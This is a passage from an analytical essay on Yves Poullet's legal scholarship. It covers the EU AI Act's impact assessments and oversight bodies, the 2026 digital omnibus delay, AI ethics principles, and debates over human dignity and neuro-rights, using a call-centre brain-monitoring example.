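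The most important addition is Article 27, which requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must say how they will use the system, which people and groups it may harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants, although hiring systems are on the high-risk list.

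Graux and colleagues warn that this assessment overlaps with the GDPR's but differs in scope, procedure and supervision. Article 27 reduces the duplication by letting the new assessment build on the GDPR one. Poullet had similarly proposed feeding the data protection assessment into a broader evaluation.

He had three further criticisms, and the Act meets them unevenly:

- **Participation.** Poullet wanted representatives of the people affected to take part in every assessment. The final Act's preamble merely suggests that deployers could consult them. There is also an advisory forum in which companies, researchers and civil society groups advise the Commission, but it does not review individual assessments.
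- **Publication.** Providers must enter most listed systems in a public database. Public bodies must register their use too, with a summary of their impact assessments, but entries on policing and migration are hidden from the public. Banks and insurers need not publish theirs. Poullet points out that US federal agencies normally publish their privacy assessments, so publication is clearly feasible. He also cites the EU's data protection directive for the police as a precedent, but the article he quotes says nothing about publication.
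- **A compliance officer.** The Act still does not require one. This matters least of the three, since many companies with high-risk systems already have a data protection officer under the GDPR.

In 2021 Poullet had also objected that citizens could not complain about a harmful system, alone or as a group. Under the final Act anyone can complain to the supervisory authority, and consumer associations can bring collective actions. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 applies even if a human makes the final decision. Article 77 lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about a high-risk system, and ask for technical tests if the documents are not enough. An equality body could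 use Article 77 to investigate how a life insurer's system sets prices, but not a car insurer's, because the Act does not class car insurance pricing as high-risk.

Poullet concedes that heavy external procedures could handicap European innovation, and he does not call for outside audits of every high-risk system. He proposes participation, publication and a compliance officer as safeguards that would make self-assessment acceptable. This is a sensible compromise, but companies have been allowed to assess themselves without most of those safeguards.

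There are options between auditing everyone and auditing almost no one. The EU already requires independent audits of online platforms that reach about a tenth of its population. The case for audits is also strong for systems used in policing and migration, because the people affected cannot go elsewhere and the public cannot see their database entries. Poullet and Bontridder had suggested outside audits for public authorities' systems in particular. Such audits would burden companies that sell to the state but spare most start-ups.

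### A multidisciplinary authority

Poullet considers some questions too general for any single assessment, including those raised by facial recognition, genetic data and individually priced insurance. If each company answers them for itself, the answers will vary from one company to another. He therefore proposed an independent European authority that would bring together regulators for data protection, consumers, the environment and other fields, with representatives of workers, consumers and civil liberties groups. It would coordinate their criteria and organise public debate.

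European data protection authorities had asked to supervise the AI Act. Poullet thought their experience justified giving them some priority, but that the wider range of risks weakened their claim to supervise it alone.

The Act created a European AI Board, with one representative from each member state, instead of the body Poullet wanted. The EU's data protection supervisor attends only as an observer. Picart-Cartron (2026), in *AI and Personal Data Regulation*, describes the result as a "mesh" of authorities. Under a French plan that was still before parliament, for example, the consumer protection directorate would coordinate the work, while the data protection authority and the audiovisual regulator would each supervise some of the banned practices. A company that is both a controller and a deployer may therefore answer to different authorities for the same system.

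Poullet was right to expect this problem, but he explains it more fully than he does his remedy. One of his models, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, was a temporary expert group that reported in October 2019 and had no binding powers. He doesn't say whether the new authority could overrule a national regulator. In the insurance case, it could expose the disagreement and arrange a debate, but a parliament would still have to decide how much risk pooling the law should require. He accepts that some of these questions may need specific legislation.

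### The timetable after the digital omnibus

The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. The European Parliament (2026) adopted an amended version on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, so that the necessary standards and support would be ready before the high-risk rules applied. The changes entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

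The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

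The omnibus includes an amendment directly relevant to Poullet's concern with discrimination. It widens the legal basis for processing data on ethnic origin to detect bias, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The GDPR normally restricts the use of such data, but a company may need it to check whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act from the opposite side to Poullet. She thinks it overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the omnibus has only postponed the problem. The delay is easier to defend than she allows, because a company can't reliably show that it meets requirements whose technical details are still missing. But she is right that a later deadline does not reduce the duties.

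The delay also affects the people the safeguards protect. It covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include the fundamental rights impact assessment. The right to an explanation is in another chapter and has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system. Until December 2027, a rejected borrower will therefore probably have to rely on the GDPR.

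## Human dignity, AI ethics and neuro-rights

Before governments began to regulate AI, they published ethical principles for it. Poullet (2021) reviewed these principles in *À propos de quelques documents internationaux relatifs à l'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle*, an editorial for a Belgian law journal. After the Commission proposed the AI Act, he wrote an updated English version, *About some international documents relating to the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

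He compares texts from four organisations. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was still negotiating a recommendation on AI ethics. The Council of Europe's expert committee, CAHAI, had published a study in December 2020 on whether an AI treaty was feasible. In the EU, the European Parliament had passed a resolution in October 2020 with a complete draft regulation attached.

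Poullet expected the Commission to find it hard to depart from the Parliament's draft, but the Commission departed from it within months. The Parliament wanted outside bodies to certify high-risk systems, whereas the Commission let most providers assess their own. Poullet notes this difference in the English version but leaves his prediction in.

### Four values

UNESCO's draft covered dignity, privacy, gender equality, cultural diversity, the environment and much else. Poullet thinks such long lists confuse the public and devalue the values that matter most. They also mix values with means. Transparency, for example, is valuable because it helps people make their own decisions and detect discrimination, not in itself.

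Poullet would reduce the lists to dignity, autonomy, social justice, and doing good while avoiding harm. He attributes these values to the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, but their four principles are respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Poullet has merged beneficence with non-maleficence and added dignity. The addition matters because some bioethicists doubt that dignity means anything more than respect for persons and their autonomy.

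He is more enthusiastic about the range of harms that the documents cover, from higher insurance premiums for the elderly to fake news and the energy that computers consume. CAHAI had pointed out that people can often go to court when an AI system violates their own rights, but that the law offers much less against harm to elections or the legal system. Poullet concludes that the public should have a right to take part in decisions about AI with wide social effects. He would also let associations sue without proving that any particular person suffered damage. In an earlier book, *Éthique et droits de l'homme dans notre société du numérique*, he argued that the state must teach people to think critically about technology and create places to debate it.

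### Ethics as an alibi

Poullet sees ethics as a process of questioning that can lead to more than one answer. A company's code of ethics is more definite, since it is a public promise to meet certain standards, but its legal force is uncertain. He therefore warns that ethics can serve as an "alibi" for refusing binding law, and he thinks the OECD's text can be read this way.

The French judge Yannick Meneceur was more critical. In *L'intelligence artificielle en procès* (2020), he listed more than fifty sets of non-binding principles and attacked the movement behind them. He cited Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who had argued in *The Intercept* in 2019 that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions. Poullet restates the charge as the claim that ethics was invented to make controversial uses of AI acceptable and win back the public's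 trust.

Poullet rejects it because he thinks the principles lead to law. European human rights law already protects the four values, legislators can build new rules on them, and judges will use the guidelines to decide what a reasonable developer should have done.

Poullet was largely right about the public bodies he studied. The Commission's expert group published ethical guidelines in 2019 that influenced the AI Act, and CAHAI's study led to a treaty. But Ochigame was mainly criticising research and principles that companies had paid for, which Poullet hardly discusses. A company's charter may delay legislation even if a UNESCO recommendation encourages it. CAHAI's position, which Poullet reports with approval, deals with this better because it accepts voluntary rules only as a supplement to binding ones, since developers' interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect.

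Poullet also represented Belgium in the intergovernmental talks on the UNESCO recommendation, according to the University of Namur. He was vice-chair of UNESCO's Information for All Programme (IFAP), which promotes access to information, and chaired its working group on information ethics. He reports that participants in the talks insisted that ethics must not become an excuse for failing to apply human rights in full. UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021. It is not binding, and it is unclear how much of it Poullet influenced.

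### The 2025 book on dignity

Poullet centred his argument in his 2025 book on dignity. The book also discusses the power of large technology companies and, according to Ground News' *The Risks of Development without a Compass of Ai and Neuroscience* (2025), draws on two lectures, one in France and one in Italy.

According to the publisher's summary, Poullet's book starts from Immanuel Kant's distinction between things, which have a price and so can be replaced, and persons, who have dignity and are beyond price. Nobody may therefore treat a person merely as a means. Poullet thinks that taking this idea seriously requires describing everything AI and neuroscience put at risk. His three levels of risk extend from individual freedoms to the environment, and the book adds a risk to humanity itself, since neuroscience may make "augmented" humans possible. In his view, the law should respond by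 proclaiming everyone's right to equal dignity and autonomy. This requires new rights, including neuro-rights, so that people keep control of the technology they have made.

Some of these steps need more support than Kant provides. He based dignity on the capacity of rational beings to act on moral laws they give themselves, a capacity that forests and rivers lack. On his view, damage to the environment matters mostly because of what it does to people. Democracy is easier to include, because the German census judgment had already connected autonomy with political participation.

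It is also unclear what another proclamation would achieve. Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already declares human dignity inviolable. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and binds member states only when they implement EU law, so a new right could apply more widely. But if the existing right is too vague to decide cases about AI, repeating it will not help much.

### Whether dignity can decide cases

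In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *British Medical Journal* that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics. She thought people who appeal to it are either restating more precise ideas, such as respect for persons and their autonomy, or using a slogan. Doctors who respect their patients already ask for consent, keep their secrets and avoid discrimination, and Macklin thought the word "dignity" added nothing to these duties.

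Suppose a call centre makes its staff wear headsets that measure electrical activity in the brain. Software turns the signals into an attention score, and managers use the scores to award bonuses. Many people would say this offends the workers' dignity. Macklin could reply that the real objections are that the workers did not freely agree, that the employer learns things that are none of its business, and that the scores may be unfair.

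Two philosophers have answered her directly. Doris Schroeder argued in 2008 that people use the word "dignity" for four different concepts and that much of the confusion comes from failing to separate them. In 2010 Suzy Killmister proposed connecting them by defining dignity as the capacity to live by one's own standards and principles. On this account, the headset could offend the dignity of a worker who believes nobody should monitor their mind, even if the scores are accurate and stay confidential. But it would not offend the dignity of a colleague with no such principle, so it is hard to base a general ban on Killmister's definition.

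Courts sometimes decide cases on grounds of dignity. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects to save other people. This reasoning is close to Kant's principle, which explains the result better than Macklin's list of consent, confidentiality and non-discrimination.

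In a more troubling case from 1995, France's highest administrative court relied on dignity to uphold a town's ban on dwarf-tossing, a show in which audience members threw a man with dwarfism. The man, Manuel Wackenheim, had fought the ban to keep his job, and he said that having work gave him dignity.

Judges can therefore use dignity to protect people's choices or to override them, which is a problem for any theory that joins dignity with autonomy. If managers in the call centre force workers to wear the headset and punish those with low scores, they fairly clearly violate the workers' dignity. The case is harder if a worker could refuse without being punished but accepts for the bonus. Respecting the worker's autonomy favours allowing it, but someone who thinks access to a mind should never be sold will object. If the law requires only respect for human dignity, the judge has to choose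 between these views.

### The case for neuro-rights

A more specific right might settle such cases. The Council of Europe describes neurotechnologies as technologies that connect with the human brain to record or change its activity. *Penser nos droits* (Abecassis, 2025), a presentation for the ethics committee of the French medical research institute Inserm, lists the neuro-rights usually proposed. They include freedom of thought, mental privacy, mental integrity, personal identity, non-discrimination and fair access to the technology.

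Poullet had explored one such right two years before his book. *IA, neurosciences et technologies* (Laurent, Poullet and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews and workshops with citizens in Lille and Namur. These were part of an International Federation of Catholic Universities project on what it means to be human in the age of AI and neuroscience (University of Namur, *NHNAI*). Participants feared that tools meant to save time would only give them more tasks, often for someone else's benefit. Many also worried that regulation would hold back research.

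Laurent and colleagues connect these fears with "mental privacy", a term they use broadly to cover the freedom to think, control over information about one's mind, the proper working of the brain, and the continuity of one's identity. The connection is loose, since people who are overloaded with work probably need shorter hours more than a right over their brain data.

French law treats the human body as inviolable and does not allow anyone to own it, because an attack on the body is an attack on the person. Laurent and colleagues ask whether the law should protect the mind in the same way. Mental privacy would then be inalienable, meaning that a person could not give it up or sell it. They present this as a question for public debate and admit that the right still needs workable criteria and limits.

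The analogy gives a clearer answer about the headset than dignity does. French law lets people consent to surgery and donate blood, but not sell a kidney. On the same model, a paralysed patient could let a device read their brain signals to move a robotic arm, but a call-centre worker could not exchange attention data for a bonus. But employers already pay people to be attentive, so legislators would have to explain why an employer may buy a worker's attention but not a measurement of it.

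### Whether existing rights are enough

The German legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argued against new neuro-rights in 2022. He mainly criticized five rights proposed by the Neurorights Initiative, a group led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste at Columbia University. Bublitz thought their proponents paid too little attention to existing legal scholarship and treated the brain as more special than it is. He also feared that adding human rights too readily would devalue existing ones. He preferred to develop established rights, such as freedom of thought.

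The call-centre example supports much of his case. An attention score for an identifiable worker is personal data, so the GDPR applies. Because employees can seldom refuse freely, their consent will rarely be valid. The employer would also struggle to show that such an intrusive measure is necessary. The AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions, though lawyers could dispute whether attention is an emotion. A new right limited to brain data would not protect workers whose employer estimated their attention from eye movements or typing, even though the effect on them might be the same.

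Judges can also draw specific limits from general rights. In the same issue of the journal, Poullet and his Namur colleague Michael Lognoul discuss a June 2022 judgment of the EU Court of Justice on the screening of air passengers for terrorists and serious criminals. In 2018 and 2019, officials who rechecked the people flagged by the automated system found that five out of six were false alarms. The Court interpreted the screening directive in light of the existing rights to privacy and data protection, and excluded machine learning that can change the screening criteria by itself, partly because passengers could not effectively challenge a result that nobody could explain. The directive's text also supported this exclusion, since it already required "pre-established" criteria.

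Supporters of neuro-rights object that this approach leaves too much to interpretation. Jared Genser, Stephanie Herrmann and Yuste argued in 2022 that existing human rights treaties do not fully cover neurotechnology. The American legal scholar Nita Farahany takes an intermediate position in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). She wants states to recognise a right to "cognitive liberty", which would guide how courts update the rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination.

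In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to give specific protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The amendment gave the Court a clear basis for its decision, but a European customer could probably have had the data deleted under the GDPR.

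Bublitz therefore seems right about neuro-rights that restate privacy for the brain. The inalienable right that Laurent and colleagues suggest is different, because it would prevent some agreements that the GDPR allows with valid consent. It would still not cover every harm. France's national ethics committee, CCNE (2026), stresses that scientists know very little about what brain recordings mean. A worker could lose a bonus because software wrongly classified a frown as inattention, and a right to keep thoughts secret would be a poor remedy for that.

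### What states have adopted

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. Article 7 requires states to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy in relation to AI systems. Poullet also pairs dignity with autonomy, but he wants a right that belongs to each person, whereas the article places a duty on states. The article contains no neuro-rights. Other articles are closer to his 2021 proposals because they cover threats to democracy and call on states to encourage public discussion of important questions about AI.

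The treaty may do little for the call-centre worker. It covers public authorities and companies that act for them, but each state has some choice about how to address risks from other private companies. It also needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The EU signed in September 2024, and in late January 2026 two committees of the European Parliament recommended that it become a party, as Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Council of Europe AI Convention*.

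The Council of Europe has not settled whether neurotechnology needs its own rules. Its *Atelier sur les droits humains et les neurotechnologies*, a workshop held in Strasbourg in November 2025, examined whether existing human rights law is adequate.

In the same month, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It deals with the headset much more directly than the Framework Convention does, because it warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. But it isn't binding, and it relies partly on explicit consent, which offers little protection to someone who fears losing their job. A national law against monitoring productivity with brain sensors would protect the call-centre worker better, and legislators could pass one without first agreeing on what dignity means.
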